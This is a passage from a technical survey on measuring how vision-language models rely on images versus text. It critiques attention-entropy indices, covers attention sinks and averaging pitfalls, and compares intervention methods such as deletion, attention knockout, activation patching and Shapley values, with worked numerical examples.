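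The paper concludes that the model attends too little to images when it needs them, but the samples may be too small to support that. The paper doesn't give bucket sizes or error bars, but the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions in each bucket. If so, the model answered 6 questions correctly with the image and 2 without it in the highest bucket, compared with 3 with the image and 4 without it in the lowest. Even if the image changed only four answers in the highest bucket, all from wrong to right, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence of a difference.

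It is also unclear which layers this MDI comes from. The highest value in any bucket is 15.6, which is below the model's average of 15.63 in the last two layers. That can't happen within the same data, so the buckets must use other layers or other questions. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to "at least in this setting", and they call both indices diagnostic statistics rather than causal measures of a modality's importance.

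In their larger experiments, which removed tokens, dropping 90% of LLaVA's image tokens, chosen by how informative they seemed, cut late-layer MDI from 15.63 to 3.46 but left accuracy on MMMU-Pro at 33.70%, compared with 33.23% for the full image. Dropping the same number at random reduced accuracy to 30.29%. On 2,000 questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 61% accuracy and an MDI of 523.83. Keeping the half of the video tokens with the most attention lowered MDI to 271.68 and raised accuracy to 64%. Keeping a random half lowered MDI to 313.70 and accuracy to 58%. MDI fell considerably both times, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether the model lost useful information.

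### Attention sinks

Language models often put much of their attention on one or a few tokens that have little to do with the question, such as the special token at the beginning of the sequence. These tokens are called attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Suppose a reading token gives 0.70 of its attention to a sink, 0.15 to the rest of the text and 0.15 to the image. If the sink counts as text, the text share is 0.85 and the between-modality entropy is 0.61 bits. Leaving the sink out and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives text and image 0.5 each, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Without the rescaling, the formula gives 0.82 bits, which isn't a valid entropy because the weights sum to only 0.30. If the sink is an image patch instead, the entropy with the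 sink included is still 0.61 bits, but the image appears to dominate.

These proportions are realistic. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten vision-language models. In the seven that use full attention, one text token received between 40% and 65% of the attention from the question. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), a study of text bias in clinical models, corrects for this by setting the attention on the beginning-of-sequence token to zero before comparing text with images.

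Sinks affect MDI too. In the example, with 24 text tokens and 576 image tokens, MDI is 136 if the sink counts as text and 25 if it doesn't. With 48 text tokens, the 136 would fall to 68, because the sink's weight is averaged over more tokens. Short questions can therefore have a high MDI just because they are short. If they also tend to depend more on the picture, question length could also explain the result in the five buckets.

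Images have sinks as well. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same few image tokens, mostly in the background, whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". These tokens' internal vectors had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the beginning-of-sequence token's vector, so the researchers used those values to identify visual sinks. Blocking the text's attention to the visual sinks had little effect on performance, but blocking its attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced performance significantly.

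*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) adds that these sink tokens are nearly identical across images, with a similarity above 0.95 before the language model's first layer. Attention to them can therefore hardly depend on what a particular image shows.

Zhang and colleagues removed visual sinks and found unusually good evidence against the strong hypothesis that a change in entropy always indicates a change in reliance. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. To remove the sinks, the researchers set the component of each sink's key in that direction to the median for the image's tokens, and left the queries and values unchanged.

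In the four full-attention models with substantial visual sinks, the edit moved attention back to the text sink rather than to other parts of the image, raising the text sink's share of the question's attention by 0.10 to 0.21. The models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and their probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. The visual sinks had received much of the attention but contributed little to the output, mainly because their value vectors were small.

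The experiment didn't measure reliance directly, but we can infer that it hardly changed. The edit affects only image keys, so the edited and unedited models are identical without image tokens. Their outputs are nearly the same with the image present, so the image must have nearly the same effect on both models.

The same edit can lower one entropy and raise another while the answers stay almost the same. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's share of the attention rose from 0.44 to 0.65. If the image's share fell by the same 0.21, from 0.35 to 0.14, the between-modality entropy would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.58 bits. The largest share of the in-image attention on any single token fell from 0.34 to 0.05. If the attention on the rest of the image had an entropy of 8 bits, removing a token with 0.34 of the in-image attention would have raised the within-image entropy from 6.2 to 8 bits.

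Discarding every token that draws a lot of attention would be a mistake. In the Gemma-4 models, the image tokens that Zhang and colleagues classified as sinks had values of ordinary size and affected the output. They also compared six ways of finding sinks, including one based on the size of the model's internal vectors, and most worked in some model families but failed in others. *Mind the Spike* (2026) measures extreme activations and attention sinks separately for image tokens, because one doesn't guarantee the other.

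Sinks also affect comparisons between models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models could therefore differ in entropy because of their language models' sinks, even if their answers depend equally on images.

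### The scale of the scores

Adding the same number to every attention score multiplies every exponentiated score by the same factor. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, points out that such a factor cancels in the softmax, so the attention weights and their entropy stay the same. Multiplying the scores by a positive number does change the weights, though the tokens keep the same ranking. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 1.20 bits. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 lowers it to 0.64 bits, and halving them to 1, 0.5 and 0 raises it to 1.47 bits.

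The scale of the attention scores can even change which modality gets most of the attention. Take one text token with a score of 4 and 100 image tokens with a score of 0. The text token gets 35% of the attention, and the between-modality entropy is 0.94 bits. If we double all the scores, the text token gets 97% and the entropy falls to 0.21 bits. Since scores are dot products, a head with longer queries or keys tends to have lower entropy than one that ranks the tokens the same way but has shorter ones.

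Changing the scale of the attention scores in a trained model can change its output, so it doesn't always leave reliance the same. Reliance can stay the same when the tokens carry the same information. If several patches show the same blue sky and have identical value vectors, the model gets the same result from attending to one of them as from attending to all of them equally. Doubling their scores may then lower the within-image entropy without affecting the answer, provided the total attention on those patches stays the same.

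### Masks and the order of the input

If 24 text tokens come before 576 image tokens, a causal mask keeps the text from attending to the image, so the text tokens' between-modality entropy is 0. The image tokens can attend to the text, and if they spread their attention evenly over the tokens available to them, their entropy depends only on their position. It is 0.24 bits for the first image token, which attends to 24 text tokens and itself, rises to 1 bit for the 24th, which attends to equal numbers of text and image tokens, and falls back to 0.24 bits for the last. An average over all these tokens would depend more on the prompt's layout than on the picture. Tokens generated after the prompt avoid this problem because they can attend to both modalities, whichever comes first.

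Some models use a sliding window, which limits attention to a fixed number of recent tokens. Most layers of Gemma-4 work this way, and in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the question came too far after the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens took the sink's place and received 63% to 81% of the in-image attention. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, between a third and half of the question's attention in these layers returned to the text. Shrinking an image also removes detail, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the window. But in Gemma-4's full-attention layers, where the question could attend to the text sink, no image token took a large share.

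### Layers, heads and the order of averaging

The conclusion can depend on which layers are measured. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image received 95% of the attention in the first two layers and 54% in the last two, for the same inputs and answers. *Look on Demand* (2026) similarly finds that image tokens receive more total attention than text only in the early layers, although text receives more per token overall. MDI also varies with depth. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it rises from 9.33 in the first layers to 92.21 in the middle, then falls to 24.46 at the end.

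Attention to an image in the early layers may also have little to do with the image's content. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) reports that attention from text to image in the first three layers follows the position of the image tokens. *SAGE* (2026) compares attention maps for different prompts about the same image and finds that they are nearly identical in the early and final layers, while the middle layers respond more to the prompt. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes visual sinks as common in early layers and sparser in deeper ones. These findings suggest using the middle layers to study how a question directs attention, but the best range will differ between models.

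Averaging attention over heads hides differences between them. If one head attends only to text and another only to the image, their averaged attention has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for two heads that each split their attention equally between the modalities. Neither pattern determines how much the answer relies on the image. To find the heads that focus on images, Kang and colleagues first discarded those that gave image tokens less than 0.2 of their attention, then checked how much of the remaining heads' image attention went to tokens other than sinks.

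The order of averaging and computing entropy matters for layers too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging the three image shares and then computing the entropy gives 0.86 bits, while computing the three entropies first and then averaging them gives 0.74 bits.

Ratios such as MDI have the same problem. The model's late-layer MDI is 33.10 in the paper, but dividing the average attention shares by the average token counts gives about 25, because an average of ratios usually differs from a ratio of averages. Averaging may also explain the results for another model, Kimi-VL. AEI must lie between 1 and MDI for any single set of weights, but in Kimi-VL's first two layers, AEI is 3.91 and MDI is 2.27. Averaging both indices over the same samples could raise AEI to at most 1 + MDI, or 3.27, so the two figures can't be simple averages of this kind.

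### What to report with an entropy

Researchers should report the number of tokens in each modality alongside the attention shares, so that readers can calculate MDI and compare the entropy with its value under even attention. For long answers, stating how many tokens the model had already generated also helps.

Researchers who report attention entropy should explain how they identified attention sinks, whether they counted them as text or image or left them out, and whether they rescaled the remaining weights. Since some sinks affect the output, the safest choice is to report the entropy both with and without them. Researchers should also specify the layers and query tokens they used, the order of the modalities in the prompt, and any limit on how far back a token can attend. They should state whether they computed the entropy before or after averaging over heads, layers, tokens and examples.

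A full description of the earlier example with a sink fits in a few lines and might read, "Between-modality entropy 0.61 bits, with shares of 0.85 for text (24 tokens) and 0.15 for the image (576 tokens); 1 bit after removing the first text token and rescaling; image before text, full causal attention; first answer token, layers 12 to 20; entropy computed for each head and layer, then averaged over heads, layers and examples."

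## Measuring reliance by changing the input or blocking attention

To test whether attention entropy tracks reliance, researchers need a measure of reliance that doesn't come from the attention weights. They can delete or swap a modality in the input, or they can block attention or replace activations, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. These methods often give different results for the same model, so whether entropy appears to track reliance can depend on which method it is compared with.

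### Deleting a modality

The simplest method is to remove one modality and measure how much the accuracy, or the probability of the right answer, falls. Most models require some input in its place, so in practice researchers replace it with black pixels, zeros, an average vector or a mask token.

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested five early models that fill in hidden words in photo captions. Replacing every image region with the dataset's average region vector made the models up to 25% worse at predicting the words. Deleting the caption raised their error at identifying a hidden object by only 1–10%. Frank and colleagues concluded that the models use the image to predict words more than they use the caption to identify objects. They suspected that noisy training labels were the reason, since the object labels came from an automatic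 detector and may have given the models little incentive to learn from the caption. The experiment compares two tasks, so it doesn't show that the image matters more than the text when a model predicts a word.

Deletion also creates inputs that did not occur in training. With the image removed, Frank and colleagues' models were worse at predicting words than a text-only model trained on similar captions. The models may have come to depend on images, but an input in which every image region is identical may also have disrupted their predictions.

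A newer experiment, in *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It replaced the photographs given to Qwen2.5-VL-3B with plain grey or random noise. On questions that check a property, such as "Is the boy holding the stick?", the model kept 43.3% of its original 86.4% accuracy, or about 37% correct. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so the replacement images must have done more than remove information. On questions that offer a choice, such as "Is the chain black or yellow?", the model kept 51.1% of its original 89.4%, or about 46% correct. Picking one of the two options at random would do as well, though Gupta and colleagues take this result as support for the view that the model answers such questions largely from language.

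### Swapping and contradicting inputs

*SIGMA* uses a permutation test, which swaps one modality between examples and counts the predictions that change. Each modality's input is still realistic on its own, although the combination may not be.

The count of changed predictions can understate reliance. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions entirely from the picture, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of all pictures. A random replacement has the same correct answer half the time, so only 50% of the predictions change even though the model relies entirely on the picture. Choosing replacements with a different correct answer fixes this but requires labels.

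Contradiction tests deliberately make the text and image conflict, for example by changing "phone" to "keyboard" in the caption of a photo that shows a phone. Researchers record whether the model detects the mismatch, or which modality its answer follows. A model that uses both modalities when they agree might still follow the text whenever they conflict, so these tests don't necessarily show which modality the model normally relies on. Rejecting altered captions also doesn't prove that a model detects the mismatch. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) tested a version of the model ALBEF that rejected every caption in the VALSE benchmark, both altered and correct.

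Many of these tests record only accuracy, which misses answers that change but stay wrong. If a model calls a red car blue, then calls it green after someone swaps the photo, the answer depended on the photo but the accuracy was zero both times. Parcalabescu and Frank describe another problem with testing models that judge whether a caption matches a photo. Given a mismatched pair, the model correctly answers "no match". It will probably give the same answer if someone deletes the photo, so the photo appears to have contributed nothing. Counting changed answers would not help in this case.

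The change in the model's full output is a better measure. In *What are You Looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) hid one image patch or one word at a time, added up the absolute changes in the output for each modality, and divided each sum by the total over all modalities. They compared two models that diagnose chest conditions from an X-ray and a written report. The models had similar areas under the ROC curve (0.892 and 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the X-ray accounted for 59% of the output change in the first model and 2% in the second. Patches that are too small make the image look unimportant, because hiding a single pixel rarely changes the output.

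### Blocking attention and replacing activations

Attention knockout leaves the input alone and stops one set of tokens from reading another. Gupta and colleagues used it to stop the answer token from reading the image tokens of the object in question. If B is the set of blocked tokens, the new weights are

ãⱼ = 0 for tokens in B

ãⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − Σ aₖ) for all other tokens, where the sum runs over the tokens k in B

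The division makes the weights sum to 1 again by increasing all the remaining weights. If the blocked tokens held 0.2 of the attention, the other weights grow by a quarter, but if they held 0.9, the others grow tenfold. A change in the output may therefore come partly from amplifying the rest of the input.

The researchers blocked attention at one layer at a time, measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, and took the largest fall across the 36 layers. Blocking one layer removes only the direct path at that layer, so the answer token can still attend to the object at other layers, or to text tokens that received the information earlier.

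On the same questions, Gupta and colleagues also replaced the object's activations with the average activation of all the image tokens, which affects every token that reads from the object at that point or later. For correctly answered questions about selecting an object, this lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.975 on average, compared with 0.074 for knockout. If these are natural logarithms, the probability typically fell to 0.38 times its original value with replacement and 0.93 times with knockout. Judged by knockout alone, the object would seem to hardly matter. Even the 0.074 may be partly noise, because the largest of 36 slightly noisy values tends to be positive even when the intervention has no effect.

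Activation patching takes the replacement from a different input. A researcher runs the model on a photo of a red car and saves the activations of the image tokens at one layer. She then runs it on a photo of a blue car and inserts the saved activations at the same layer. If the answer moves from "blue" to "red", those activations carried information about colour that the answer depends on. A common score is

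(patched − original) / (donor − original)

where each term is the log-probability of "red" minus that of "blue" in the corresponding run. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch reproduced the donor's preference completely.

Patching can identify what information the activations carry, whereas deletion only shows that something useful was removed. But the two photos should differ only in colour, or some other difference may have changed the answer. Their image tokens also have to line up. Even then, a patch can combine activations that would never occur together. If both photos lead to the same answer, the denominator is close to zero, which makes the score meaningless. Like knockout, a patch at a late layer leaves earlier copies of the information in place.

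### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who cooperate. Here the players are the modalities, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the modalities in the set S. With n modalities, the Shapley value of modality i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of modalities in S. The second bracket is what modality i adds to that set, and the first is a weight that averages over all the orders in which the modalities could arrive. With text and an image, this reduces to

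φ(text) = ½ [v(text) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(image)]

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives a numerical example for a model that predicts a brain-tumour patient's risk from a tissue slide and gene-activity data. The model's output is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with only the slide, 0.6 with only the gene data and 1.05 with both. The slide's Shapley value is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (1.05 − 0.6) = 0.425, and the gene data's is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1.05 − 0.4) = 0.625. The two values add up to the full output of 1.05.

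A modality's Shapley value averages its contribution with and without the other modality, while deletion measures only the loss from removing it when the other is present. The two measures differ most when the modalities carry the same information or when the model needs both. In the table, an output of 1 means the model gives the right answer, and the output with neither modality is 0.

| Case | Text only | Image only | Both | Loss from deleting text, image | Shapley values of text, image |
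|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only the text matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When the modalities are redundant, deleting one does not reveal its contribution because the model can still use the other. Shapley values detect both contributions, but they are the same whether either modality is enough or the model needs both.

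Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) report in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that such redundancy is common in vision-language models. They ranked methods for explaining models' answers, once by disturbing the image and once by disturbing the text. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Parcalabescu and Frank introduced MM-SHAP, which computes a Shapley value for each word and image patch, adds up the absolute values in each modality, and reports the text's share of the total. About 40 tokens have 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, so they sampled 81 at random. For LXMERT, an early vision-language model, the text share was 35.5% when captions matched their photos and 62.8% when they didn't, so one model can rely on different modalities for different inputs. The text share barely followed accuracy. When a counting test switched to numbers that biased models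 tend to get wrong, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%.

Some of that stability may come from the sampling. Random errors in signed values cancel out over many examples, but taking absolute values first prevents this and makes a token with no effect appear to have some. Parcalabescu and Frank used roughly equal numbers of words and patches, so this noise would pull the score towards 50%.

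They also compared three methods on LXMERT's answers to questions about images. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 31% without the image and to 8% without the text. The permutation figures use a score by Gat and colleagues (2021), who measured the accuracy lost when a random image or text replaced the right one. The last column divides the text figure by the sum of the text and image figures.

| Method | Text | Image | Text's share |
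|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, accuracy points lost | 64.5 | 41.5 | 61% |
| Permutation, accuracy points lost | 41.6 | 32.5 | 56% |
| MM-SHAP | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the deletion result reflects the task more than the model, since a model can infer from "How many...?" that the answer is a number but can infer very little from a photo without a question. They agree with Frank and colleagues, who found a visual preference in LXMERT, rather than with Gat and colleagues, who found a textual one. But their evidence for a visual preference comes from matching captions to photos, where the text share averaged 41.9%. Their score on question answering is almost balanced between text and image, so the disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of task.

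### Interactions and shared information

InterSHAP measures how much of a model's output comes from combining modalities. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, designed it to work without labels, with more than two modalities and on single examples. For two modalities, the interaction is

v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither)

In the tumour example, the interaction is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05. Each modality's Shapley value includes half of this. *MSCR* (2026), which uses InterSHAP to evaluate a training method, subtracts that half to get the modality's main effect. The main effects are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the interaction is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%, of the total. The glioma paper gets 2.4% because it counts only one half as interaction and leaves the other in the slide's main effect. Results from different papers are therefore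 comparable only if the papers use the same formula and the same method of removing inputs.

Published InterSHAP scores can be very low. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective to encourage interaction, which raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour-detection dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records. A model can score low and still rely heavily on both modalities, as the tumour model does, if it only adds their effects together. To separate interactions from additive effects, *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) recommends comparing a model with the best purely additive model and with its own predictions after the interactions are removed. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes the same kind of interaction for each pair of image patch and word. Positive values mean that the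 pair contributes more together than separately, and negative values suggest redundancy or conflict.

A different approach divides up information instead of output. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, split the information that two modalities carry about the model's output into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

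R is redundant information, available from either modality. U₁ and U₂ are each unique to one modality, and S is synergistic, available only from the two together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives sarcasm as an example of synergy, since it can show in the mismatch between someone's words and expression. Amit and colleagues group the model's internal vectors into clusters and estimate the four parts from how often clusters occur together. They define a modality's contribution as its unique information divided by the total unique information. On a standard question-answering dataset, text's contribution was between 53.6% and 60.9% in four models.

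This score leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it would be 0/0 in the first two cases of the Shapley table, where neither modality has any unique information. It also measures a statistical association between internal vectors and outputs, without any intervention, and a text vector may already contain information from the image. In one of the paper's own checks, replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's contribution only from 57.4% to 52.3%, which the paper's discussion describes as an increase. If every example received the same filler, the text could not explain any differences between outputs, and its contribution should have been close to zero.

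### Uncertainty about the next token

Another measure also uses entropy, but not the entropy of attention. *Escape the Language Prior*, the May 2026 study of audio reasoning, computes how uncertain a model is about its next token without the recording and subtracts how uncertain it is with it:

Δh = H(next token | text) − H(next token | text and audio)

Each H is the Shannon entropy of the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary. Both runs use the same question and partial answer, and in the paper's diagnostic analyses they also use the same trained model. If the model assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four instruments without the recording and is certain of one with it, entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, so Δh is 2 bits. The formula doesn't use attention weights, so a model can have a high Δh with high or low attention entropy.

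Δh is a deletion test that measures how removing the audio changes the model's uncertainty, so it can miss a complete change of answer. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 without the audio, and the reverse with it. Both entropies are 0.47 bits, so Δh is 0 even though the answer reversed. A measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities would detect this change. For example, half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

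The partial answer can also hide reliance on the audio. If the model has already written "a dog is barking", removing the recording may barely affect the next sentence, even though the description came from the audio. The paper finds that Δh correlates with the decline in attention to the audio during long answers, but copying information from the audio into the text could contribute to both trends. In its training experiments, the text-only reference stays fixed while the other model learns, so Δh includes the effects of both training and the audio.

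### A minimum test for claims about entropy

Researchers who claim that between-modality entropy indicates reliance should measure both on the same examples, in the same model. The entropy and the attention shares come from the unaltered input. Measuring reliance requires at least one intervention per modality. For a model that receives a photo, a caption and a question, the researcher can swap the photo and, separately, the caption, while keeping the question fixed because swapping it would change the task. For each swap, the researcher records the distance between the output probabilities before and after, written R(image) for the photo and R(text) for the caption.

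Low entropy does not identify the favoured modality, so it should predict how lopsided reliance is:

D = |R(text) − R(image)| / (R(text) + R(image))

D is 0 when both swaps have the same effect and 1 when only one swap has an effect. It is undefined when neither swap changes the output, and researchers should report how often that happens. If the weak hypothesis is right, examples with lower entropy should tend to have higher D. Comparing the text's attention share with R(text) / (R(text) + R(image)) is a separate test of whether the model attends more to the modality it relies on more.

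The test also needs a matched random control, because almost any disturbance changes the output a little. For a swapped photo, the control could be the same photo with a slight random crop. For knockout, the control is to block the same number of randomly chosen tokens, as Kang and colleagues did in their study of visual sinks. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control when they disabled the feed-forward step at the answer token for questions about an object's attributes. This lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.77, compared with a combined 1.08 for the 13 text positions before it, so the effect was specific to the answer position.

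Researchers should report a rank correlation, such as Spearman's, with a confidence interval. A rank correlation measures only whether examples with lower entropy tend to have higher D, and doesn't assume a linear relationship. A correlation of −0.3 from 50 examples has a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to −0.02, which is compatible with a strong relationship or almost none. With 500 examples, the interval narrows to about −0.38 to −0.22. If several questions share a photo, researchers should compute the interval by resampling photos rather than questions, because treating related questions as independent makes the interval too narrow. They should also report how well the token counts alone predict D, since those counts affect the entropy too.

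## From attention weight to output

Interventions measure how much the output depends on a modality, while entropy describes the attention weights at one step inside the model. The model performs several more calculations to get from those weights to the output, and each can change how much a modality affects the output.

### The weight multiplies a value vector

A token's contribution depends on the length, or norm, of its value vector as well as on its attention weight. Suppose a reading token gives 0.9 of its attention to an image token whose value vector has a norm of 0.1, and 0.1 to a text token whose value vector has a norm of 2. The contributions have norms of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The image receives 90% of the attention but supplies 0.09 / 0.29, or about 31%, of the summed norm, while the text supplies the other 69%. The between-modality entropy is 0.47 bits when computed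 from the attention weights and 0.89 bits when computed from these shares of the norm.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Kobayashi and colleagues, turns this correction into a method called norm-based analysis. It replaces each weight α with ‖α f(x)‖, the norm of the weighted vector, where f(x) is the transformed vector of the token receiving attention. By this measure, most of the visual sinks that Zhang and colleagues edited contribute little despite their large weights.

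Norms are still only a rough guide to influence because they ignore direction. Suppose the choice between "red" and "blue" depends only on the first of two coordinates, and the image contributes (0.09, 0) while the text contributes (0, 0.2). The text's contribution is more than twice as long, but only the image affects the choice. Contributions can also cancel out, as (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) do, even though their norms add up to 0.4.

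A long vector may also carry no information about the input, as when an image token contributes the same vector for every photo. Reliance depends on how much the contribution changes from one photo to another, which the norm for a single photo doesn't measure.

### Heads, residual connections and feed-forward networks

An output matrix transforms each head's result, and the layer adds up the transformed results. Suppose one head gives the image 0.9 of its attention and has a transformed result with a norm of 0.1, while another gives text 0.9 and has one with a norm of 3. Averaging the two heads' weights gives each modality half of the attention and an entropy of 1 bit, but nearly all of the combined result comes from the head that attends mostly to text.

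The residual connection then adds this result to the reading token's existing vector, a step that the attention weights don't reflect. If a word's existing vector has a norm of 5, and attention adds the 0.09 from the image and 0.2 from the text in the first example, the image supplies less than 2% of the sum of the three norms, even though it receives 90% of the attention.

A small addition can still decide the answer, because the feed-forward network that follows isn't linear. In the original transformer, this network sets negative intermediate values to zero. Take a unit that computes max(0, t + v − 1), where t comes from the text and v from the image. With t = 0.8 and v = 0.3, the output is 0.1. The text supplies 73% of the sum t + v, but removing either term reduces the output to 0. If t rises to 2, the output is 1.3 and removing the image lowers it only to 1, so the same image contribution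 can be essential or minor depending on what it is added to.

### Do the heads that attend to the image matter most?

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a head's attention to the image indicates its importance. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photo, using photos for which the models answered correctly.

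They first cut off one head at a time from the image by replacing the image's keys and values in that head with average ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit (its score before the softmax) in 80% of cases. They suspected that the other heads were compensating, so they cut off many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

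π̂(x) = x·θ + b

Here x has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each head cut off from the image. The predicted logit, π̂, is on a scale where the measured logit is 0 when all heads are cut off and 1 when all are intact. Each coefficient in θ estimates one head's contribution. In every model, these predictions explained more than 77% of the variance on average.

To check the coefficients, Kim and colleagues cut off every head, then restored them in order of importance. Ordering the heads by θ recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than ordering them by image attention, by the effect of removing each one alone, or at random.

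A head's coefficient did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little to the answer.

This may be partly because they averaged each head's image share over all roughly 20 text tokens in the prompt, most of which received little image information. When they let the important heads pass image information to only three tokens (two pieces of the role label that precedes the answer, and the final colon), LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the logit that those heads produced. Attention from these three tokens alone might have predicted importance better.

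Attention was more informative about which parts of the image mattered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image token's attention weight correlated at 0.70 with its estimated contribution, although many tokens with high weights contributed little. This supports using attention to find relevant image tokens, but not judging a head's importance by its image share.

Kim and colleagues tested attention shares rather than entropy, and the lack of a correlation between share and importance doesn't strictly rule out one between entropy and importance. Between-modality entropy is low when the image share is near 0 or near 1, so it could follow importance in a way that the share does not, although their results give no evidence that it does.

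### Text tokens can carry the image

Under joint self-attention, a text token that has attended to the image may then hold visual information. Later tokens can get that information by attending to that text token, but this appears in the attention weights as attention to text.

An early sign of this came from attempts to make models faster. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings*, deleted all of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens partway through the network. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photos, deleting them at layer 24 lowered performance by only 0.5% in the 7B model and 0.6% in the 13B model. The best layer for deletion was about 16 for ScienceQA and 25 for TextVQA. A small network that chose the layer for each input reduced LLaVA-1.5's computation by up to 45.7% without lowering performance.

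Once the image tokens are gone, text receives all the attention and the between-modality entropy is zero in every remaining layer. The answer can still depend on the image because the text tokens took in visual information in earlier layers. Wu, Lin and colleagues say the image tokens no longer contribute to the reasoning, which is true of the tokens in those layers but not of the information they supplied. They also found that the entropy of attention among the text tokens barely changed when they deleted the image tokens at a late enough layer.

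Later studies disagreed about the route visual information takes. Neo and colleagues (2025) found that the last token of the prompt receives an object's identity directly from the image, while Zhi Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the information always passes through the words of the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tried to reconcile these findings by testing models on naming an object, describing where one object is relative to another, and locating an object within the image.

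One experiment used activation patching on pairs of images that had different answers to the same question. It replaced the vectors of the question's text tokens at every layer with those computed for the other image. If the answer switched to match the other image, the visual information must have come through the text tokens. A separate experiment used attention knockout at every layer to stop either the last token or the question's tokens from attending to the image.

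The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The synthetic images show simple coloured shapes, and the natural ones are mostly photographs.

| Task and images | Answers that followed the patched text | Accuracy change when the last token can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when the question can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
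| Relative position, synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model's answers almost always followed the image tokens when it named objects and the text tokens when it described relative positions. Patching one layer at a time showed that information about position moved into the text tokens in the middle layers, and that replacing the image tokens after that point no longer changed the answer. In those later layers, the last token's attention to the image has little effect on the answer, however large its share.

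The route also depended on whether the prompt listed the possible answers. With the list, object naming shifted towards the text route, although accuracy hardly changed (100% with the list and 97.9% without it on natural images). Rephrasing the question without adding a list had no such effect. Entropy measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore describe a different route from entropy measured on open questions about the same pictures.

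The knockout results are strong evidence that the last token's entropy does not measure reliance. Blocking this token's attention to the image left it attending only to text, so its image share and between-modality entropy fell to exactly zero in every layer. But accuracy changed by at most 3.6 percentage points, whereas replacing the image with a black one reduced it to between 9.6% and 26.4%, depending on the task. The model therefore still relied on the image through other tokens.

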